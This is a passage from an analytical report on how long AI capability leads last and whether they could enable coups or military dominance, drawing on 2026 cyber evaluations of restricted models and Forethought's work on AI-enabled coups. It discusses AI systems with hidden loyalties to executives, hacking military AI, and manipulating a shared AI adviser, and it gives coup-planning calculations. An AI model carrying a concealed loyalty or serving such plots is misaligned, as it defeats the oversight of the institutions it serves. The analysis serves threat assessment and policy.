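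A failed attempt to seize power is different, because the government would probably confiscate the company's chips or arrest its managers, and the company would not build a next model. The leader keeps its 0.825 chance of having a lead next year only by doing nothing. If it acts, that chance falls to 0.0625, and the best policy on the original die is to wait for a 3 or more. A company confident of staying near the front can therefore wait for a good moment to seize power. A company or government that expects to fall behind for good has more reason to act during its one lead.

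An AI model is also far more general than an exploit, which works only on systems that contain a particular flaw. The holder of a single exploit has to choose between spying on an enemy today and sabotaging its power stations in a war. An AI leader can use the same model for spying, business and research in the same week. Some of these uses, most obviously research on the next model, make the lead more likely to survive. Stealth (the chance that the lead survives being used) is then higher than persistence (the chance that it survives if saved). Using the lead now also raises its expected future value, so the leader should start at once. The leader has to choose between using its lead and saving it mainly when a use would alert or provoke others. It can hold back the one operation that would reveal its intentions and still use most of its model's abilities.

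The end of an AI lead is also more dangerous for the leader than the end of an exploit is for the attacker. A software fix makes customers safer without giving them a new means of attack, whereas the spread of AI gives a rival the ability to attack as well as defend. Neither model includes this danger. It makes a leader more reluctant to do anything that would help a rival catch up, such as revealing a capability for a minor gain. It also makes the leader more inclined to take any action that would stop the rival from catching up at all, which is the usual argument for preventive war.

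The analogy also breaks down after the secret is out, because many exploits keep working against anyone who is slow to update. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a fix for office computer software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. According to IT Brew, Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were already known to be using, up from 32 the year before. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that much of the exploitation seen in companies involves known flaws.

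Some targets are updated much more slowly than others. Tierney and colleagues found that phone software received minor updates every 20 days on average, and industrial control systems every 178 days. An AI leader's opponents also update their defences at different speeds, so the leader may have longer to act against an electoral commission with year-old defences than its lead over rival laboratories suggests. But once those laboratories catch up, they can attack the commission too.

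## Cyber operations: the restricted models of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a short lead in a dangerous capability. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic alone had a model that could reliably break into the most widely used software. The company used much of that lead to help defenders. Later events give some idea of how long the lead lasted, how much defenders fixed in that time, and what a less scrupulous owner could have done.

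### What Anthropic found and withheld

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small team had used it for several weeks to search for unknown software flaws. They found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Human experts checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

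To attack a system, a hacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit that uses it. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but very poor at exploiting them. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine and had a working exploit the next morning. Anthropic had not specifically trained it to write exploits. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so rivals making the same improvements could expect to gain it too.

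Carlini and colleagues thought AI would eventually help defenders more than attackers, as earlier tools for automatically testing software had done. They worried about the transition because more than 99% of the flaws had no fix on the day of the announcement. Anthropic therefore decided against a general release until it had better safeguards to block dangerous requests.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed who would get the model in the meantime: eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. OpenAI was not a partner, but Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was finishing a similar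 model for a small set of companies.

### How far ahead the model was

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (interval 1 to 5).

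These figures measure distance from a trend rather than a lead over a rival. On the old trend, a score like Mythos Preview's would have come in about November and one like GPT-5.5's in about July. If OpenAI had kept improving at the old pace, it would have needed roughly four more months to match Mythos Preview's score. The intervals are so wide that the true figure could be anything from zero to about a year.

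Harder tests showed a clearer difference. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and the model tries to turn each into an exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported that Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, for 21 of the flaws. Only one other model achieved this kind of exploit, and it did so twice, with the help of special software built around it.

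Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, because no public benchmark was hard enough to measure this. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

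The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them matters because defenders can fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. If older models could already find many of the same flaws, defenders could have started months before April, while AI was still bad at building exploits.

Some of the disagreement about the model came from confusing two versions. An early version, taken from partway through development, was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. The version that Glasswing members received in April was much stronger. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a model that finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower. This was evidently the early version, since the April version later finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's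 *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the April version was the first model to complete all the institute's simulations. People who compared GPT-5.5 with the early version reasonably concluded that Anthropic had almost no lead, but the partners were using the stronger April version.

### When others caught up

The date when others matched Mythos Preview depends on the follower and on which of its abilities they had to match.

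| Follower | What it could do | When | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | Matched the early version on the institute's tests | 30 April | 3 weeks |
| Kimi K3 (open) | Finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts | July | Over 3 months |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | Built complete attacks on its own | September | About 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Doubled Mythos Preview's score on a test of complete attacks | By late September | Under 6 months |

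Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the institute's hardest tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. By July, four closed models on public sale had finished The Last Ones, according to NIST. The testers had turned off safeguards that were active in the public versions, so an attacker who could not get around them still had to wait for an open model.

Kimi K3's results show why a single test can be misleading. It finished the network that only Mythos Preview could finish in early April, but it built no full exploits for the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models built about 20. GLM-5.3 came much closer in September. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as good as Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. If GLM-5.3 counts as one, it took about four.

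OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra clearly overtook Mythos Preview, the April version. On a benchmark that requires a model to plan and carry out a whole attack, Mythos Preview had succeeded 29% of the time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. In April, Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* had cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. This turned out to be roughly right, since the AI Security Institute had already tested GPT-6 Astra by 28 September.

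Anthropic's staff had been testing the model for about a month before the announcement, and many partners had used it for several weeks. Anthropic therefore had a lead of about six months over people who had to wait for an open model, and its partners had a slightly shorter one.

### Whether defenders finished in time

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this kind of head start an *adaptation buffer*, the limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. Toner argues that the best AI system keeps getting more expensive to train, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Keeping that ability away from criminals for good would therefore require ever more intrusive controls. Toner would rather delay its spread and use the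 time to strengthen defences. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had similarly argued for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, because controlling its spread becomes harder as more developers appear.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open equivalents, and forecasters can do so by spotting a dangerous capability earlier, so that defenders start before any model has it. Toner warned that the buffer might still be too short, especially if owners of critical infrastructure found it very hard to change their security practices.

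Defenders found a great many flaws during the Mythos buffer. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the model's ability, because Anthropic had paid for up to $100 million of searching and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The cause matters less than the result when judging whether defenders used the time well. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that the leading models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks.

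Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. Anthropic's policy was to publish details of a flaw no later than 135 days after reporting it to the people responsible for the software, which means 20 August for a flaw reported on 7 April. If the fix came out only then and took another six months to reach 90% of machines, as fixes for office software sometimes do, most users would not be safe until February 2027. That is about five months after the buffer ended, since GLM-5.3 was available in September 2026. Many fixes were much faster, and the three flaws that Anthropic described in its announcement had already been fixed.

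Goldstein pointed out that Glasswing would at first reach only a tiny share of the world's vulnerable infrastructure. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks told him that power plants and water systems often run software that nobody has updated for years, because an update could stop other equipment from working. Anthropic said that defending the world's infrastructure might take years.

Attackers did not immediately exploit the delay. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that this would probably change because defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. In late November it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, mainly because free hacking software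 had, in its view, become easy to combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The timing fits the arrival of GLM-5.3, but the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new abilities. The rise may therefore have more to do with cheaper attacks than with the spread of Mythos Preview's special skill. Either way, many organisations still had weaknesses that a mediocre hacker could use, even after defenders had removed thousands of flaws that only an excellent one could have used.

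### The December test

By December the best closed models were well beyond Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network much harder than The Last Ones. The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, with a route to success built in. Zero Energy followed many of the recommended security practices, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

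GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models built or repaired tools and ran their own experiments, which the institute had not previously seen in its simulations. The institute agreed with OpenAI that both models had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules.

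Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had disabled the safeguards that block hacking requests, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would have to get past its safeguards. OpenAI's staff, or someone who stole the model, might not have to, and they matter most to the question of what the owner of a lead could do.

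For such an owner, hacking takes up little of a short lead. Four months is about 2,900 hours, long enough for a single copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, working at its median speed, to break into about 190 networks like Zero Energy one after another. A hundred copies could do the same in little more than a day, for about $32,000. Alert defenders would stop some break-ins, but even if they made each one take ten times as long, a hundred copies would need only about two weeks. How long a cyber campaign takes depends mostly on the time needed to choose targets and decide what to do once inside.

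An open model should be able to take over a network like Zero Energy by about May 2027, if open models stay about six months behind in hacking. That gives organisations less time to reach a higher standard of security than they had to fix individual flaws. They need a higher standard because the one Zero Energy met was not enough. The institute's chief executive said they had expected the network to hold out much longer.

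### Whether such a lead could win political power

If Mythos Preview had been kept secret, its owner would have known of thousands of undisclosed software flaws in April, been able to exploit many of them, and had perhaps five or six months before the public had anything similar. The owner could have broken into the networks of a great many companies and government departments. The political value of that access would have depended on how the owner used it.

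The most visible use is disruption, such as shutting down banks, telephone networks or a ministry's computers. This would do a great deal of harm and might help someone already trying to seize power, but it wouldn't give the attacker any authority. Victims can also restore their systems, as Saudi Aramco did after the attack on its workstations. An attacker who knew of many more secret flaws could strike again, but defenders would learn more from each attack about how the attacker was getting in.

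Spying suits a short lead better because the stolen information can stay useful after rivals catch up. An intruder can also leave a hidden way back into a network, which may still work after the owner has fixed the original flaw. A government that read its opponents' messages for a few months could learn their plans, identify their informants and donors, and collect material for blackmail, all of which could help it entrench its power. The same information would be less useful to an outsider with no police or courts to act on it.

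Taking control of a state requires officials and soldiers to obey the new rulers, so hacking could at most support it. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that, for ordinary threats, AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

A lead in hacking may still make coups more likely, because it reduces the number of people a plot needs. Plotters may want to cut off a government's communications, follow the movements of loyal commanders and delay the units that could block their way. This used to take many skilled people, any of whom might refuse or talk. If each member had a 2% chance of giving the plot away, a plot of 200 people would have less than a 2% chance of staying secret, while a plot of 20 would have a 67% chance. Mythos Preview let engineers without security training do the work of specialists, and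 a thousand searches for flaws in one operating system cost less than $20,000. A handful of people inside an AI company might therefore do what used to require part of an intelligence agency.

But the calculation assumes that AI can replace most of the people in the plot. It can replace hackers and analysts, but the 200 may include 150 soldiers who have to occupy buildings, and any of them could leak the plan. If AI replaces only the other 50, the chance of keeping the plot secret rises from less than 2% to about 5%. Hacking would help much more if the armed forces relied on autonomous weapons that plotters could take over or switch off. Such a plot might need very few soldiers, but only in a country that had already deployed those weapons widely.

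Another objection is that plotters cannot rehearse a coup. Mythos Preview failed to finish the institute's simulated network in most of its first ten attempts. A spy can quietly try again the next day, but plotters need several attacks to work on the same night, against systems that people are watching. If they needed ten attacks and each had a 90% chance of success, all ten would succeed only 35% of the time. The newer models' perfect record on Zero Energy weakens this objection, but that network had no active defenders. Plotters could also break in weeks beforehand and wait, although they would then risk discovery for longer.

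The plotters' opponents may also have an equally good model. OpenAI soon began offering vetted experts its own restricted hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A government with access to either company's model could have looked for the same flaws as the plotters, but only if it knew that it needed to look. Anthropic had told American officials about its model, which a company planning a coup would not do.

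Project Glasswing reduced the danger of a surprise attack, but it also gave Anthropic, a private company, the unusual power to decide which organisations were important enough to protect first, with no law governing the choice. A company that wanted political influence could offer early access to friendly governments and make critics wait. Anthropic could not have kept such influence for long, since OpenAI had an alternative within weeks. By October, Anthropic was letting qualifying security professionals apply for access to its newer models.

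## Coups: seizing a state from within

Plotters need soldiers and officials to obey them, so they cannot take over a government by hacking alone. They usually learn within a day or two whether they will be obeyed. A four-month lead is far longer than the coup itself, but preparing for the coup may take much longer than four months.

### How long coups take

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded. They define an attempt as an illegal and open effort by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting leader. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it avoids counting brief takeovers as successes. The leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup, for example, removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three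 days.

The success rate of about 50% makes coups look easier than they are. Powell and Thyne left out plots that never became open attempts, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. Plots that the police broke up in advance therefore don't count as failures. Plotters also tend to act only when they expect to win. Attempts are rare, too. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a later analysis of the same data, counts 491 since 1950, about one for every 25 years of a country's history. More than two thirds of the original 457 were in Africa and the Americas and only 12 were in Europe, so the figures are a poor guide to the chances of a coup in a rich democracy.

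A recent coup attempt in Niger was over in about a day. *Inside 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that around midnight on Friday 28 August 2026, soldiers took comrades hostage at an air base in the capital, and fighting broke out near the presidential palace. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that state television went off the air for just over an hour and that the presidential guard retook the base with Russian help. A diplomat told the Associated Press that the mutineers sought support from units outside the city, but they evidently did not get enough and had lost by late Saturday.

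### Why officers join the likely winner

For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. According to Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Officers find it hard to tell who is winning, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

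A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer expects to lose *A* if he joins a coup that fails, and *B* if he stays loyal to a government that falls. If he thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, he does better to join when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*A*, or *p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

If joining a failed coup is twice as bad for a soldier as backing a government that falls, he should join once he thinks the coup has more than a two-thirds chance of success. Plotters can raise his estimate without recruiting anyone else by convincing him that most of his colleagues have already joined. This calculation leaves out his opinion of the government. It also leaves out the option of staying in barracks, which tends to help whoever holds the capital.

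Plotters therefore try to seize the main broadcaster early and announce that they have won. According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact" and found that higher-ranking plotters were more likely to succeed. A general can call the other commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone has agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, each commander has good reason to believe that the others have agreed.

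Beliefs can change in hours, but preparing a coup takes much longer. Plotters have to find out who would join them without asking anyone who would report them. The Portuguese officers who overthrew their country's dictatorship on 25 April 1974 did it in less than a day, but they had begun meeting the previous September. A group that started from nothing when it gained a four-month AI lead would lose the lead long before it was as well prepared. AI could help it identify discontented officers, but somebody would still have to win their trust. A group that had already recruited its officers could wait until the last few weeks before the coup to use the AI.

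### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research institute Forethought in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in detail how AI might make coups easier. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

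Even dictators rely on people who can refuse an order. If AI systems replaced soldiers and civil servants, a leader could have them built to obey him alone. He might not need to hide their loyalty to him. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict.

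An AI system could also have a *hidden loyalty*, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. The authors thought it would be very difficult in 2025 to put such a loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. They expected it to become easier once AI does most AI research and few people see how new models are made.

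The third danger is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else. This could happen if one project pulls ahead of the others, or if a few people inside a project keep its best model for themselves. Many employees now use their company's most advanced models, so they know roughly what the models can do. If AI replaced those employees, the chief executive might be the only person who knew what the company's best models could do.

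### What exclusive access would be worth

Forethought argues that once AI progress accelerates, a delay of months could create an enormous gap in capability. Companies already hold models back for months, and Forethought expects them to share their most dangerous capabilities even later, if at all. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that in the four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress as three years at the earlier pace. The report compares that much progress to the difference between GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, and ChatGPT.

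Three years of progress in four months would be nine times the earlier speed. If effective compute previously doubled every six months, three years of progress would bring six doublings, and the leader would end the four months with 64 times its starting amount. A follower four months behind at that point would face the full 64-fold gap. METR's main estimate for Anthropic in 2026 was a speed-up of 1.9 times, which would produce about seven and a half months of earlier progress in four months. The largest gaps therefore depend on a degree of automation that no company has reported, though an executive could have a smaller advantage today.

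It is also unclear how much a better model would help someone win a power struggle. In the August 2025 AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson recalled studies in which AI was about as persuasive as the most persuasive people. He expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding, because it takes longer to find out whether a political plan works than whether a program does.

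Davidson also thought it was "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI in important institutions. The obvious use of exclusive access would be to ask the AI how to get loyal systems adopted there. Without those systems, a leader would need both AI clever enough to design overwhelming weapons and factories that could build them quickly. Exclusive access therefore mostly helps with preparation, which may take longer than the lead lasts.

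### How long each route would take

The report describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI and two ways to use AI in a more traditional seizure of power. It gives no timetable, so the durations below are rough estimates based on past coups and on how long institutions take to adopt new technology.

| Route | What must be in place first | Decisive phase | What a short lead adds |
|---|---|---|---|
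| Armed forces that openly obey one leader | Widespread autonomous weapons, built to follow his orders: years | Hours to days | Very little |
| Armed forces with a hidden loyalty | Widespread autonomous weapons that have passed every inspection: years | Hours to days | Makes the loyalty harder to detect at first |
| Hacking the armed forces | Widespread autonomous weapons: years. Access and usable flaws: weeks or months | Hours to days | A chance to find flaws before defenders do |
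| Secretly building a private force | Automated research, robots and factories: probably years | Days | A head start on design |
| Officers' coup with AI help | Willing officers, and perhaps an AI adviser that most of the military uses: months or years | Hours to days | Better planning, hacking and deception |
| Elected leader removes checks on his power | Office, political support and control of government AI: years | Months or years, often with no single decisive day | Help in some of the political fights |

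The first three routes all require armed forces that already rely on autonomous weapons. The forces would not have to be fully automated, because small groups have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup. According to the report, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson told AXRP that control of 10% of military AI systems could suffice if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A rule requiring military robots to stay out of politics would therefore help anyone who secretly controlled a few of them.

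Automating even 10% of a large army would take years. The authors expect AI research and military competition to speed this up, perhaps at the expense of safeguards. But a president who spends five years acquiring a loyal robot army does not need a better model than anyone else on the day he uses it. Davidson said such a president would not need brilliant strategic advice either, because the plan is so obvious. Fast diffusion would do little to prevent this kind of coup, because the president would still command the robots even if every company in the world had the same model.

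A short lead matters much more for hacking. A small team using Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks. Military systems would be harder to reach and study, but if the search took two months and the attack one night, both would fit within a four-month lead. The plot would work only if defenders had not found the same flaws and many weapons shared them. The report describes shared flaws as plausible if AI from a single project had designed most of the weapons.

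Of the four military routes, only secretly building a private army doesn't depend on the state deploying autonomous weapons. The report claims that one AI project could contribute more thinking to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. That would save time on design, but the weapons would still need materials, power and factories. In the report's scenario, the company first earns or raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge industrial base, so the dangerous capability comes from a long period of dominance. A leader who already owned suitable factories would need less time.

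Singh's account of coups best fits another of the report's scenarios, in which most officers use the same AI adviser and the plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support. This manipulates the officers' beliefs directly and could work within hours, but only if the military already depended on one product. It would fail if enough officers phoned each other or if rival services gave them different answers.

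### Who has to catch up

In a coup, the people whose compliance matters are all in the same country: soldiers who might refuse orders, judges who might declare those orders illegal, legislators who might remove the leader, and citizens who might strike or protest. If a Chinese laboratory matched the plotters' model a week before a coup in Washington, American soldiers would learn nothing new about whether their colleagues would resist.

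These people also need to catch up on different things. A soldier needs to know what other soldiers will do. A judge may understand the law and still need someone to enforce a ruling. When plotters in Turkey seized the state broadcaster in July 2016, President Erdoğan appeared on a private channel by mobile phone video call and asked people to go out into the streets. The coup attempt had collapsed by the next morning. Erdoğan had no technological advantage, but he could show millions of people at once that he was still free and had not given up.

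The spread of AI models from abroad can help a coup's opponents if the models reach them. A government or company could cut opponents off from a closed model, but not from an open-weight model that a newspaper or parliament was running on its own computers. The newspaper or parliament would have to install the model and learn to use it before the coup began, since there would be no time afterward.

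### Whether similar AI would stop a plot

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked Davidson why, if powerful AI can help people stage a coup, everyone else can't use it to stop them. Forethought partly agrees with this objection. It recommends giving a project's board, many of its employees, auditors, courts of public opinion such as the press, and legislators from several parties the same access to the project's strategic abilities as its executives and the head of state. Where sharing a capability would be too dangerous, it wants several independent groups to be able to monitor how the capability is used.

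This defence would be most useful during the long preparation. Legislators could use AI to search military contracts for unusual command arrangements, and auditors could use it to test models for hidden loyalties. They might not need the best model. Someone who planted a loyalty during a four-month lead would have to keep it hidden for years, until enough weapons were in service. Davidson pointed out that a new test could expose it five years later if anyone had kept a copy of the model.

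Suppose that auditors examine a model every three months and have a 10% chance of finding a hidden loyalty each time. The loyalty has a 90% chance of escaping the first audit but only a 28% chance of escaping all twelve audits over three years. This assumes that the audits are independent. If they all relied on the same inadequate test, they might all miss the loyalty, and better AI would help only if it led to better tests. The auditors also need access to the model and its training records, and they should not depend on an AI adviser from the company they are investigating, because it might share the hidden loyalty.

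Having AI as capable as the leader's helps opponents less when he acts openly. They may see what he is doing and still be unable to stop him, since he decides whose orders the military systems follow. Davidson noted that outsiders could not simply install their own AI on the army's robots. An opposition party with an excellent model can write a persuasive legal challenge, but if the court is slow or the government ignores the ruling, the robots will still follow the president's orders.

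On the day of a coup, better analysis may matter less than reliable communication. Similar AI could help loyal officers identify a forged order or a fake video of a general surrendering, but they would have to trust its answer, act within hours and let other units know what they were doing. An army that bought its systems from several companies would have a stronger defence, because no single company could control them all. Davidson agreed that it would be much less clear that a company could pull off a coup if a rival controlled half the military.

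Wide access to AI is a good defence against plots that depend on secrecy or better hacking, if defenders get it early. It does much less against a head of state who already commands an automated army. Preventing a coup by such a leader requires rules about whose orders the weapons follow, and legislators would have to adopt those rules before the army bought the weapons.

### Objections and replies

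Historically, rulers have needed the cooperation of civilians as well as soldiers. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that it returned power to a more democratic one. He argued that a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate. That is reasonable for a largely automated economy, but it does not help someone with a better chatbot and a four-month lead, because hospitals, ports and power stations would still need their staff after a coup. Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors argued in 2025 and 2026 that institutions adopt AI much more slowly than it improves. That is a strong reason to doubt that a lead could enable a coup within a few months, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could enable one ten years from now.

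People might also notice preparations for a coup in time to stop it. The report argues that AI could do research and manufacturing without employees who might alert the authorities. But factories need land, electricity and deliveries, so some preparations would still be visible. An elected leader has less to hide because he can present each step as a lawful response to some threat. People may see what he is doing for years and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

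Soldiers in established democracies are usually loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Davidson accepts that an American president would get little help from today's military in staging a coup. He worries that robots might follow whatever rules their buyers gave them, and that a president could claim, as commander-in-chief, that they should obey him. He thinks this would go against the clear intention of the Constitution, but he is not confident that its text forbids it. Legitimacy would still be valuable to such a president, so he would probably use as little force as possible.

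A company would find it harder to claim authority over the army, so it would probably need to build hidden loyalties into the army's AI systems. Davidson conceded that this might be impossible, because armed forces would use hundreds of different systems, and contractors and security staff would check them. He also knew of no weapons manufacturer that had used its own products to stage a coup. But manufacturers have always needed soldiers to operate their weapons, and autonomous weapons would remove that obstacle.

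Filan suggested that fear of the AI itself might deter a company. An executive who could train a model to hide its loyalty would have reason to wonder whether it was hiding other aims from him. Davidson replied that a company willing to sell the model widely must already have judged it safe enough. But he agreed that plotters would want to rush their AI into the military, and that a company worried about losing control of it might hesitate. This fear may be strongest when the lead is most valuable, because nobody has had much time to test a model that has just improved very quickly.

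Foreign governments might also intervene. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, argued that AI powerful enough for a takeover could give its controllers complete and permanent control of the world, so every country except the one leading in AI had an interest in preventing such AI from existing. Those countries would have to recognise the danger in time and have some means of acting on it. The Russian troops who helped Niger's government, for example, were already based at the capital's airport. The report gives Gabon in the 1960s as an example of a coup by only 150 soldiers, but French troops flew in and restored the president within about two days, so the coup failed by Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule.

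No foreign army could do the same in Washington or Beijing without risking nuclear war. Other governments could refuse to recognise the new rulers, impose sanctions or shelter the opposition, but these measures take weeks or months to have much effect. The report adds that very rapid AI progress might give the leading country such an advantage that whoever seized power there could eventually dominate other countries too.

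## Military advantage over rival states

Coup plotters need their own country's soldiers and officials to cooperate, but a state that wants to dominate a rival faces forces that will resist and may have nuclear weapons. It needs either the means to defeat them or a threat so serious that the rival gives way without fighting.

### Aschenbrenner's claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that a lead of months could be decisive, but he limited that claim to the case of a rapid intelligence explosion. His 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, mostly discusses leads of years. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991.

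He expected billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, at least ten times the twentieth-century pace. At ten times that pace, four months would bring only about three years of progress. To gain the 20 to 30 years that separated the coalition from Iraq, the leader would have to move at 60 to 90 times the twentieth-century pace.

Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of months could be enough doesn't depend on most of this research. He suggested the first superintelligent systems might be enough by themselves, before anyone deployed them widely. They might shut down an opponent's military by hacking it, threaten its leaders with small drone swarms, or design new biological weapons. The hacking could start at once, but someone would have to manufacture and deliver the drones and pathogens.

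The Gulf War also took much longer than its 100 hours of ground fighting. The ground attack began almost seven months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The coalition spent most of that time moving troops, then bombed for more than five weeks. A four-month lead that started with the invasion would have run out before the ground attack.

Aschenbrenner himself wanted the United States and its allies to lead by about two years. He wrote that a lead of only two months would leave them no margin for safety, and that a narrow win would probably be a pyrrhic victory.

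### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years, about twelve times as long as a four-month AI lead, the United States had the most powerful weapon ever made. Its main rival, the Soviet Union, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, yet the United States still did not dominate it.

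One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. Norris, Cochran and Arkin, in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, count at least nine in mid-1946 and 13 in mid-1947. According to Sandboxx, a military news site, factories at full capacity could make about three a month, instead of the seven the Manhattan Project had predicted, and the total reached about 50 by mid-1948. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher figures of 11 for 1946, 32 for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949, perhaps because they are year-end counts. The early bombs were also heavy, awkward and slow to assemble. The first mass-produced model went into production in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

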